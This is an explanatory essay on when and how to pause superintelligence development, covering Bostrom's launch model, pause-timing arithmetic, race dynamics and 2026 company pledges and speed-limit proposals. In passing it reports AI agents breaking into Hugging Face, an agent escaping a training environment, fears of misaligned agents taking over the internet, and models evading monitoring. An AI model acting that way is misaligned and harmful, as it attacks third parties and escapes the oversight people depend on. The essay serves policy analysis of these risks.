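Trammell and Aschenbrenner, building on a 2020 paper by Aschenbrenner, argue that people who care about humanity's long-term survival should often want faster technological progress. In their basic model, the yearly risk of extinction depends on how advanced technology is. A society that moves through the dangerous levels twice as fast spends half as long at each one. Going faster therefore lowers the total risk if the yearly risk eventually falls close to zero. If it never does, extinction is eventually certain at any speed.

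They illustrate this by imagining a shock that returned the world to its state in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again. If such shocks happened often enough, one of those standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

Growth can also help by making a society more willing to spend on safety, because richer people lose less by giving up some consumption and have more to protect. The risk may therefore rise while a society is getting rich and fall once it spends heavily on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this path an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern economists have proposed for pollution. In their example, the yearly risk is about 0.1 percent today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving in the long run. Jumping ten years ahead would raise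 that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

That gain is small compared with the risk of a launch. It would disappear if moving ten years faster raised the risk of a single launch by just over one percentage point.

The argument also applies mainly to dangers that last as long as a technology exists, such as nuclear arsenals. The danger from launching a superintelligence is mostly a *transition risk*, which comes from introducing the technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that speed may raise or lower this kind of risk. If each new technology carries a fixed chance of disaster, developing it sooner only changes when the disaster might happen. But if introducing several at once makes each one harder to control, going faster makes a disaster more likely.

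Their main result also assumes that all technologies speed up together and that governments respond sensibly to the dangers. The result doesn't cover speeding up AI while safety research and regulation lag behind, which could increase the risk. They say explicitly that they aren't arguing against regulation, since growth helps in their model partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

*Differential technological development* describes an earlier attempt to compare these dangers, using a survey of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk. That comparison found that faster AI progress could easily reduce humanity's overall exposure to the most extreme risks, because advanced AI could help address the others. The result depends on how dangerous the participants thought AI was compared with the other risks, and they answered long before today's AI systems existed.

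### The dispute over Bostrom's moral assumptions

When Bostrom posted his 2026 paper online, much of the discussion concerned its exclusion of future generations. One critic argued that this moral assumption determines the conclusion. If only existing people count, and superintelligence is their only route to a very long life, then they should gamble on it, and the paper's tables only add detail. The critic also complained that the paper presents the comparison with surgery as simply correct, when it is correct only for someone who accepts that assumption.

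Bostrom replied that he had stated the restriction to "existing people" in the title. He did not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thought it might be part of a more complicated view, or be represented in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly where delegates for different moral theories bargain over what to do. Philosophers often work out what follows from a view without accepting it. He pointed out that he had done the same for the impersonal view in several earlier papers, and asked whether the critic objected to those too.

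The critic's complaint about presentation is partly fair. The abstract states the restriction, but its recommendation of a short pause is worded so that a hurried reader could take it for general advice. The critic exaggerates, though, in saying that the assumption settles everything. Within the person-affecting view, the best wait still ranges from nothing to decades, depending on the starting risk and the rate of safety progress.

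Bostrom also argued that real governments have even narrower concerns, giving little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now and not much to foreigners alive today. The critic answered that governments plan for climate change decades ahead and for nuclear waste over centuries. The critic added that nearly all politicians would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died. Bostrom replied that countries spend far less on long-term problems than on their current citizens, and often leave debts to later generations.

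Both can be right. Government budgets show that people care less about future generations than about themselves, and the infertility example shows that they still care enough to make extinction worse than eight billion separate deaths. Jones's models also miss this difference. He notes that they treat a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, although many people think extinction is worse.

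Some philosophers have a principled reason to leave future generations out of the decision. Almost any large policy affects who meets whom, when they have children, and therefore which people are born. Different people would be born after a launch in 2030 than after one in 2060, so hardly anyone born under one policy could complain that the other would have been better for them. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom uses this to explain why the person-affecting view gives almost no weight to later generations in practice. Defenders of the view add that it isn't obviously altruistic to create happy new people while existing people are suffering. But the same reasoning implies that a painless end to the human race would be no loss in itself, which few people accept.

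One could also count only existing people but include everything they care about. Many of them want their children to have good lives and humanity to continue. Bostrom discusses concern for relatives and expects it to roughly cancel out, because grandparents might accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake while younger people might want to hurry for their parents' sake. That doesn't cover the wish for humanity to survive, which is a reason only for caution. Bostrom said in the discussion that this wish would need a separate analysis.

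One rough compromise gives equal weight to the share of the possible extra life that existing people receive and to humanity's chance of a long future. At 10 percent safety progress, the threshold for launching now is then about 11 percent. If humanity's future gets nine-tenths of the weight, the threshold falls to about 3 percent. These weights are arbitrary, and someone who counted every possible life equally would reject the compromise because the future would contain vastly more people than the present.

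Other readers pointed out that death isn't the worst possible outcome. A small group that controlled a superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's model treats every failure as a quick death, so adding such outcomes would lower the acceptable risk on both views.

### Consent

A calculation of what is best for people doesn't settle whether anyone may take the risk for them. One reader objected that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's own wishes and lets a planner choose the date. Many people dislike the idea of living much longer, some for religious reasons, and would be risking their lives for something they don't want.

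Requiring everyone's consent would not solve the problem, because some people would always refuse and so rule out a launch at almost any level of risk. Nobody has asked the old and the sick to consent to a delay either, though many of them will die during it. Future generations can't consent to launching or delaying, and whether most of them ever exist depends on the decision.

A company that launches a superintelligence, however, creates a new danger for people who never agreed to it, whereas a delay leaves people facing dangers that already exist. Medical ethics treats these differently, and a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient even when the operation would probably help. On this view, a launch needs public approval, such as a decision by elected governments, as well as a favorable calculation. A majority vote would be weaker than individual consent, but societies usually decide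 this way on risks that people can't avoid separately. The American polls of 2026 are little reason for a company to assume it has such approval.

Bostrom writes that his calculations do not on their own imply any particular policy, because nobody fully controls when superintelligence arrives, and the methods used to change that date may do harm.

### If disaster is nearly certain

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the starting figures rather than the moral view. They think a superintelligence built in the near future would almost certainly kill everyone, so there is no real chance of a cure to weigh against the danger. The ban they propose would also cover the computing infrastructure for advanced AI and research into better algorithms. According to *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where they both work, the institute's research scientists also expect "an unprecedented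 catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade.

Bostrom remarks that, on their view, building superintelligence would be far worse than sentencing all of humanity to death, because only 16 percent of death sentences in the United States end in an execution, and people live for about 22 years on average after receiving one.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the risk, both moral views count against launching now. At a 99 percent risk, launching would give existing people an average of 14 more years of life, compared with 40 if nobody ever launched. Even waiting 60 years would be better for them if the work done in that time cut the risk to 5 percent. Their average remaining life would then be about 330 years in Bostrom's model, although more than three-quarters of them would die before the launch.

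The main disagreement is therefore about the evidence for near-certain disaster and how much safety work can achieve. Counting future generations changes the answer when someone thinks Yudkowsky and Soares might be right. Suppose a developer sees a 10 percent chance that they are right and the risk of disaster is 99 percent, and otherwise expects a 5 percent risk. The overall risk is then about 14 percent. If safety work cuts that by 10 percent a year, the best choice in Bostrom's model is to launch now if only existing people count, but to wait about 26 years if all generations do.

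## How to act when the date is unknown

The launch models assume that a developer already has the system or knows when it will have it. Governments and companies have to make many decisions before either is true, while informed forecasts still range from 2027 to the second half of the century. They may well act too early or too late, and the two mistakes have different consequences.

### Too early or too late

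Suppose a government spends the 2020s training specialists and building laboratories to test AI systems, and AGI doesn't arrive until 2050. The government will have spent the money sooner than necessary, but most of what it bought will still be useful. If it instead does nothing and AGI arrives in the early 2030s, companies could release dangerous systems without safeguards while officials improvise the rules.

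Preparing early is worthwhile if the chance of needing it soon is greater than its cost divided by the loss it would prevent. If that loss would be twenty times the cost, a chance above 5 percent is enough. LEAP's experts give AGI a 20 percent chance by 2039, and Kokotajlo gives superhuman AI a more than 50 percent chance before 2029, so they could support the same preparations despite their different dates.

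Sarma and colleagues warn that this reasoning can justify almost any expense, because someone can always point to a larger catastrophe. They add that some harms of acting early are easy to miss. Rules that only large companies can afford to follow keep out smaller rivals, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey of AI researchers, sees a much larger asymmetry. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she calls the stakes of overregulation "minuscule" compared with those of regulating too little. That is plausible for testing laboratories but much less so for a long halt, since a superintelligence that could prevent most deaths would save up to 62 million lives for each year it arrived sooner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years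 later, yet he still argues for slowing down.

Restrictions can also make AI more dangerous. In one of Gan's simulations, a rule forces a company to use most of its computing power for customers and safety research, which slows its progress. If the safety research turns out to be useless, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer running dangerous systems. Restrictions that do work can have serious drawbacks. Gan's plan for doing safety research first cuts the risk from 75 percent to 8 percent, but it leaves customers with no service for 30 months.

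A false alarm also makes later warnings less credible. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, supports preparing to slow AI but warns that badly judged attempts could cause a backlash without making anyone safer. A government that halted development in 2027 and saw no sign of danger might struggle to win support for a second halt in 2032, even if the danger were real by then.

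Some people fear that a halt would never end. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment, so a pause would probably frighten investors and leave only slow improvements in chips to drive progress. Grace thinks society is unlikely to forget about something so valuable. She compares the worry to a person on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again. AI research did recover from the slump of the late 1980s and 1990s, which supports Grace, but the recovery took years, and people who are old or ill now might not live to see the end of another slump.

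### Waiting for proof

*Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that experts are better at judging whether a technology is possible than when it will arrive. It notes that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew two years later, and that fusion power has been "twenty years away" for half a century. MIRI expects the arrival date to stay uncertain until superintelligence is imminent or already exists, so policymakers who want to prevent it will have to act before they know how much time is left.

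MIRI gives two reasons why new evidence may not settle the date. First, AI has already done most of the specific things that sceptics once said it couldn't, such as translating text and playing Go. What remains is hard to define, so another success would be weak evidence of how close superintelligence is. Second, progress may involve thresholds. Chimpanzee and human brains are broadly similar, but humans crossed some threshold that gave them very different abilities. AI that can improve itself might cross another one within months.

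A warning can be useful without a date. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the example of Leo Szilard, the physicist who foresaw nuclear chain reactions. In his 1939 letter warning the United States about nuclear weapons, he could not have said that the first test was six years away.

Recent events only partly support MIRI's claim. METR's report on Anthropic led all the AI Futures Project's forecasters to expect a SAR in 2027, so evidence can narrow a forecast before the milestone arrives. But Naam and Tadepalli read the same report and were not persuaded. If informed people still disagree this much after one of the most detailed outside investigations so far, a government that waits for them to agree may wait until the system exists.

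A government that waits for proof will therefore probably act too late, but that doesn't mean it should impose its strictest measure today. MIRI supports a ban mainly because it believes disaster is nearly certain. Someone who thinks the risk is 5 percent could agree with everything MIRI says about dates and still choose only to prepare.

### Plans for 2027 and for later

In his post on the new forecasts, Mowshowitz says a plan is bad if it needs more time than we would have if superintelligence arrived in 2027. He also says a plan is bad if it assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer.

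A ten-year research program fails the first half of the test if it is the only thing anyone does. A campaign that uses all its money and political support to warn about 2027 fails the second half, because it would have little left if 2028 began without a disaster. Mowshowitz thinks humanity is unlikely to lose control of its future in 2027, but he considers the possibility realistic enough to plan for.

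In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) applies the first half strictly. Jurkovic expects superintelligence around early 2028 if nobody slows down, and infers that in many futures where the leading company fails to make its AI safe, only a pause or very strict pacing within the next 6 to 12 months would prevent a catastrophe. Jurkovic also argues that most people who work on AI safety outside technical research are following plans that would produce results too late.

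*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) recommends the AI Futures Project's plan, which is to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If the negotiations fail, developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. The plan suits an early date because it starts at once, and it would still be useful if superintelligence were further away. It is unclear whether anyone could carry it out.

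In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) suggests a way to limit the harm if an early pause turns out to be a mistake. One company would stop training more capable models, move the staff to safety and product work, and resume training if its pause didn't lead others to pause. The company would lose some time but keep its research team.

Different plans can cover different dates. A government can fund research that takes ten years and also prepare an emergency pause. Mowshowitz says he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027, so the most useful plans for the earliest dates may be those that delay it.

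### A pause now or a pause later

Suppose a superintelligence would have a 20 percent chance of killing everyone at launch, and a government can order a single one-year pause. If it pauses now, safety researchers have only today's models to study, and their work cuts the risk by a tenth, to 18 percent. If it waits until the system exists, they can study the system itself and cut the risk by half, to 10 percent. But by then a pause may be impossible, in which case the risk would stay at 20 percent.

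Let *p* be the chance that the late pause will still be possible. Waiting for it gives an expected risk, in percent, of

10*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 20 − 10*p*

This is below 18 when *p* is more than 20 percent. Counting only the risk of extinction, the government should therefore wait if it thinks the late pause has more than a 20 percent chance of being possible.

The threshold is the risk reduction from the early pause divided by the reduction from the late one, here 2 points divided by 10, or 20 percent. If a year's work on today's models could cut the risk to 15 percent, the threshold would be 50 percent. Including deaths from disease and old age during the pause lowers the threshold from 20 percent to about 14 percent, because a government that waits and then can't pause hasn't delayed the benefits by a year.

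If the government can pause twice, the risk falls to 9 percent. But the early pause may change the chance of the later one. If the late pause would have a 50 percent chance of happening on its own, adding an early pause lowers the overall risk as long as that chance stays above about a third. A backlash against the first pause could push it below that, while practice at checking that companies had stopped could raise it. The blog Planned Obsolescence argued for slowing down now and slowing down more later, and said the most important pause comes just before a company trains a model that could make humans obsolete.

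Preparing for the late pause may be better than either option. In the example, each ten-point increase in *p* cuts the expected risk by one point, so preparations that raised *p* from 30 to 50 percent would reduce the risk as much as the early pause, without delaying anything. Carlsmith calls such preparation "building the brakes". Jurkovic wants outside organizations to start by measuring AI progress, the automation of AI research and how companies divide their computing power, since no one can enforce a pause without knowing these things.

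### Will a late pause still be possible?

If superintelligence comes soon, governments may not have time to set up any way to slow or pause its development. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. A law that takes two years to pass can support a late pause in 2032, but not one in 2027.

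Secrecy reduces the chance further, because a company will probably know that it has a dangerous system before anyone else does. Outsiders could learn this only from the company, a leak or the system's effects, and even METR's report on Anthropic reached the public without most of its key evidence. Sarma and colleagues therefore argue that governments need trusted access to the most advanced systems before release, and staff who can evaluate them.

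A rapid feedback loop leaves less time for a decision. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that, at full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from automating all of a company's programming to outperforming top experts at virtually every intellectual task. In Gan's main scenario, a short pause stops being worthwhile after about month 16, because the current system is by then dangerous to keep running and little development remains for new safety research to make safer. Officials who spent a year and a half deciding whether the loop had begun would be too late for such a pause.

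Better algorithms also make late pauses harder to enforce. Carlsmith points out that they let developers get more from each chip, so any computing power outside the controls becomes more dangerous. Governments can track large data centers far more easily than they can track ideas for better algorithms.

These obstacles compound, because a late pause requires someone to recognize the moment, have the authority to act and act quickly enough. If each step has a 60 percent chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the late pause has a 22 percent chance, barely above the threshold in the example. If each step has a 50 percent chance, the late pause has a 12.5 percent chance, which is below the threshold, so the government in the example should pause now.

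On the other hand, political support for a pause may grow. Patel's podcast interview with Kokotajlo and Erdil opens with the objection that "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." Carlsmith thinks attitudes could change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world. Jurkovic thinks lobbying the US government for a pause within the year makes sense mainly if there is an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face attack. Such an incident might create the support, but relying on one means hoping for a disaster that persuades people and that we can still recover from.

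The example may also overstate the advantage of waiting. It assumes that a late pause is five times as effective as an early one, and it counts only the risk at launch. Gan's model includes the danger of running powerful systems in the meantime, and compares a year's pause when AI automates programming with a year's pause later. If safety research does not become more productive as AI improves, the earliest pause is best, cutting the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 15 percent. The earliest pause is still best if the productivity of safety research triples.

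Delaying the pause is noticeably better only if both research becomes three times as productive and half of what researchers learn early on stops applying to later systems. In that case, the best pause starts about nine months in and cuts the risk by 47.9 points, compared with 44.8 for the earliest pause. Waiting would then be worthwhile only if the later pause had at least a 94 percent chance of being possible.

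The threshold can therefore be anywhere from 20 percent to more than 90, depending mainly on how much better late research is and how dangerous it is to wait. Nobody has measured either. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano sees a 50 percent chance of disaster if companies go as fast as they can, and wants them to stop improving their most advanced algorithms now, until security and safety research catch up. Stopping now makes sense for someone who expects the dangerous period to begin within months, but someone who expects it in 2045 should put more effort into developing ways to slow or stop AI development.

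### RAND's advice

Sarma and colleagues at RAND suggest that governments prepare for AGI the way military planners prepare for a possible war over Taiwan, without first agreeing how likely it is. Governments would start with measures that are useful on any timeline, such as technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track their progress, and forums where countries can coordinate. Companies can add safety research. If AGI arrives within a few years, many of these preparations won't be finished, so governments should begin at once with whatever they can do fastest.

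Other policies should follow different kinds of evidence:

| Policy | When to act |
|---|---|
| Security and safety rules | When AI demonstrates a dangerous capability, even before release |
| Support for research and training | Continuously, whatever the forecasts |
| Help for workers | When jobs, wages or productivity change |

Sarma and colleagues recommend planning security around the earlier plausible dates. Governments can wait for economic evidence before helping workers, but they have to build the unemployment and retraining systems in advance because that takes years.

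They also ask forecasters to make predictions that depend on policy. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, similarly argues that people's choices change AI's risks. He wants companies to wait before using a new model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and that Amodei proposes a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days.

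Forecasters could estimate when a SAR would arrive with no wait, a 14-day wait and a 90-day wait. If a company produced a new model every four months, the 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by at most 12 percent and the 90-day wait by at most 75 percent. The real delays would be shorter, because the company could keep using its previous model while it waited.

### Have the triggers been met?

Sarma and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on observable triggers for reconsidering a plan. They give two examples, either of which should lead people who expect AGI to arrive late to revise their assumptions.

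| Trigger | Evidence by early December 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| AI can complete multiweek software projects on its own | The newest models finish tasks that take a person about one working week | Nearly |
| AI substantially automates more than half of AI research | Claude led an estimated 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August | About halfway |

If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as it has recently, it would reach two weeks around March 2027. That probably means AI would succeed half the time on tidy test tasks, so AI that can reliably complete ordinary two-week projects would come later.

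The evidence on the second trigger is weaker. A straight line through Claude's February and August shares crosses 50 percent around February 2027. But the shares are one company's own estimates, and leading a project is not the same as automating it.

Two of RAND's other indicators have changed more clearly. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues wrote that AI was well below expert level on the FrontierMath benchmark and had limited ability to carry out complex security operations on its own. By September, AI had scored 94 percent on FrontierMath, and in July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

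Both triggers may be only months away, so governments should already be deciding what they would do when AI meets them. Sarma and colleagues advise against "trip wires" that set off a fixed response, because people often dispute what a threshold signifies and the right response depends on circumstances. They also note that AI has passed professional exams and quickly mastered benchmarks designed to last for years, but no single milestone has changed policy much.

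That history is also a reason to worry about triggers that commit nobody to anything. If officials wait until AI has met a trigger to argue about what it means, they may run out of time for a late pause. A government could avoid this without fixing its response in advance. It could decide now who must meet within days of a trigger, what information companies must give them, and what powers they will have to order a pause.

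## Whether competing developers can go fast and stay safe

The case for building superintelligence "as soon as possible but safely" assumes that somebody can choose the speed. But several companies are trying to build it, and one that slows down can't make the others slow down too. The power to order a pause is also of little use if the order applies to only some of them.

### The race problem

Suppose two companies, A and B, are equally close to superintelligence. A successful launch is worth 100 to whoever controls it, and a catastrophe is worth nothing to anyone. If the companies go at the same pace, they split the 100, but if only one goes fast, it gets 90. The chance that a launch kills everyone is 4 percent if both go slowly and 20 percent if either goes fast, since one careless launch is enough.

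| | B goes slowly | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slowly | A 48, B 48 | A 8, B 72 |
| A goes fast | A 72, B 8 | A 40, B 40 |

The two companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 48 if both go slowly and 40 if both go fast, so both would prefer that they both go slowly. But A gets more by going fast whatever B does. If B goes slowly, A gets 72 instead of 48, and if B goes fast, A gets 40 instead of 8. The same is true for B, so both go fast and end up with 40 each.

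The table leaves out that the people running the companies would die too. Suppose A's chief executive values the world's survival at 200, on top of A's share of the prize. If B goes slowly, A now does better by going slowly, which gets it 240 rather than 232. If B goes fast, A still does better by going fast, which gets it 200 rather than 168. Each company would then slow down if it could trust the other to do the same.

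Slowing down unilaterally makes sense only if it reduces the overall risk. If A's restraint cut the risk from 20 to 12 percent while B raced on, an executive at A who valued survival at more than about four times the prize would go slowly, and that is a low threshold when everyone's life is at stake. If A's restraint cut the risk only to 19 percent, the executive would have to value survival at about 32 times the prize to go slowly. Someone can therefore care a great deal about safety and still race if they believe their own restraint would hardly reduce the risk.

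### The argument for staying in front

If somebody will build superintelligence anyway, it may be better for the most careful developer to get there first. Anthropic's strategy relies on a related argument, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a "race to the top". A company shows that careful practices are possible, and the market pushes its rivals to copy them. Amodei distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. For example, when recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

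A lead also gives a developer time to pause before launch. In Bostrom's scenario, the risk from a system falls from 20 percent to 14 percent after 3.6 months of study and to 10 percent after 1.3 years. A 3.6-month lead would therefore be enough to achieve more than half of that reduction.

But leads shrink when the whole field speeds up. If a rival is six months behind at the old pace and then doubles its speed, it needs only three months to catch a leader that has stopped.

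Amodei admits to "a real tension", because his strategy works better for the leading company, but being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race for superintelligence as well as a race for safety. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate", so getting rivals to match them does little to make up for speeding them up. He also points to Amodei's concession that a company in second place can still influence its rivals, though less. Anthropic might then keep much of its influence while speeding up the field less.

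Nobody has measured either effect, so it is hard to say whether Anthropic has made the world safer on balance. Another weakness of the argument for staying in front is that any developer can use it. If three companies each sincerely believe they are the most careful, at least two are wrong, but all three will race.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out the safeguards the company needed at each level of capability, and once committed it to pause if it couldn't put them in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

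Anthropic removed this commitment on February 24, 2026, and its explanation was a version of the race problem. It said that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero (2026), *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive told Time that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation, in a statement reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

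That is a reasonable reply to rivals who are going fast, but it makes the problem of trust worse. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. A company that might have slowed down if it trusted Anthropic to do the same now had less reason to.

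### The September calls to slow down

On August 18, a few weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It described stronger safeguards and disclosed early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI launched Astra less than three weeks later.

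Days after the launch, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that companies shouldn't keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer", because their methods for aligning and monitoring models were still too weak. Mink reports in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that Pachocki wanted voluntary commitments to become mandatory standards, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. At a staff meeting, Altman then discussed a voluntary pause alongside rivals, though Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement might be difficult.

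Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. He had changed his mind about the speed of development because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and because he had seen from the attack on Hugging Face what misaligned agents could do together. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of such agents could take over the entire internet.

He argued that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compared studying them to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are much more informative, so he now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

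His plan has three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei warns that some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of checking compliance seriously.

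*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, both responded favorably. But Karpf doubts that the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. A limit that slows everyone equally would tend to preserve the leader's position, so rivals have reason to distrust one the leader proposes, even if the proposal is sincere.

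President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown that month, but on September 29 he and several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to his outside evaluators. The White House also moved toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

Beijing has also shown some concern. In November, an essay in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Both that warning and the hotline would make it easier to start negotiating, though neither limits how fast anyone builds AI.

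### What the companies did in November

On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In February it had dropped its promise to pause, so meeting the threshold did not by itself stop development.

Eight days later, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the February decision. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* reports that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Some signers were safety researchers and others favored faster development, so they probably agreed more about Anthropic's inconsistency than about what it should do instead. The next day, Anthropic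 went public and raised $81 billion.

On November 30, Amodei defended Anthropic's record, writing that it had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He also announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company's 14-day wait before using a new model to build the next one could grow over time (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). It had also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

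Amodei described Anthropic's actions as voluntary first steps toward the legislation he wants. He said no particular incident prompted the training delay.

OpenAI has also slowed down on its own. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training environment.

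Companies can accept short delays without an agreement, so the simplest version of the race problem, in which nobody ever slows down first, is wrong. But six weeks is less than a tenth of the 18 months that the AI Futures Project expects between automated programming and TED-AI if development continues at full speed. A company would find a delay much harder to accept if it expected to lose the lead as a result.

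### A speed limit based on perplexity

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits for the whole industry on the same day as Amodei's essay. They wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. In 2023, they and Ilya Sutskever had argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would be risky and would require "something like a global surveillance regime". In the new proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman still call it "imperative" to keep building smarter AI.

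Under their plan, companies would agree on limits to AI's capability relative to people, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They favor using *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to decide when a model has reached a limit.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. Its *pretraining loss* is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it assigned to the piece that actually came next. Its perplexity is e raised to the power of that loss. A model with a loss of 2.3 has a perplexity of about 10, which means its average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely pieces. If further training cut the loss to 2.0, the perplexity would fall to about 7.4.

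Loss is a useful measure because it has kept tracking progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. It also gives companies a number to agree on, which "AGI" does not.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea on December 4 and published his own company's figures. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also described three drawbacks. One is that loss measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, it practices tasks such as programming and learns from rewards. This can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss, as four OpenAI models show:

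| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.

Kaplan's second objection is that the measure is easy to game. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he thinks a developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong, and lose almost nothing by doing so. His third objection is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behavior. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

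Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the actual dangers but harder to measure, and outsiders depend on the companies for much of the data, as the redactions in METR's report showed.

Choosing a measure is only part of the problem. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In the payoff table, a company gains 24 points by going fast while its rival goes slowly. If cheaters were always caught, a penalty of more than 24 points would remove the temptation. If inspectors caught only half of them, the penalty would have to exceed 48 points, almost half the value of superintelligence. Inspectors would also have to catch the company before it launched,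 because a fine would matter little to a company that owned a superintelligence and wouldn't matter at all after a catastrophe.

### Three kinds of pause

Bostrom discusses pauses by a single company, by a government and by agreement among many governments. These pauses differ in how long they can last.

| Kind of pause | Who has to agree | What limits its length |
|---|---|---|
| The leader uses up its lead | One company | The next company catches up |
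| Government moratorium | One government | Developers abroad catch up |
| International ban | Every country able to build superintelligence | A country cheats or withdraws |

A developer in the lead can slow down without a new law or anyone's permission, but only as long as its lead lasts. A moratorium in the United States would end the race among American companies but not the race with China. An international ban could last for decades, but it is the hardest of the three to agree on and enforce.

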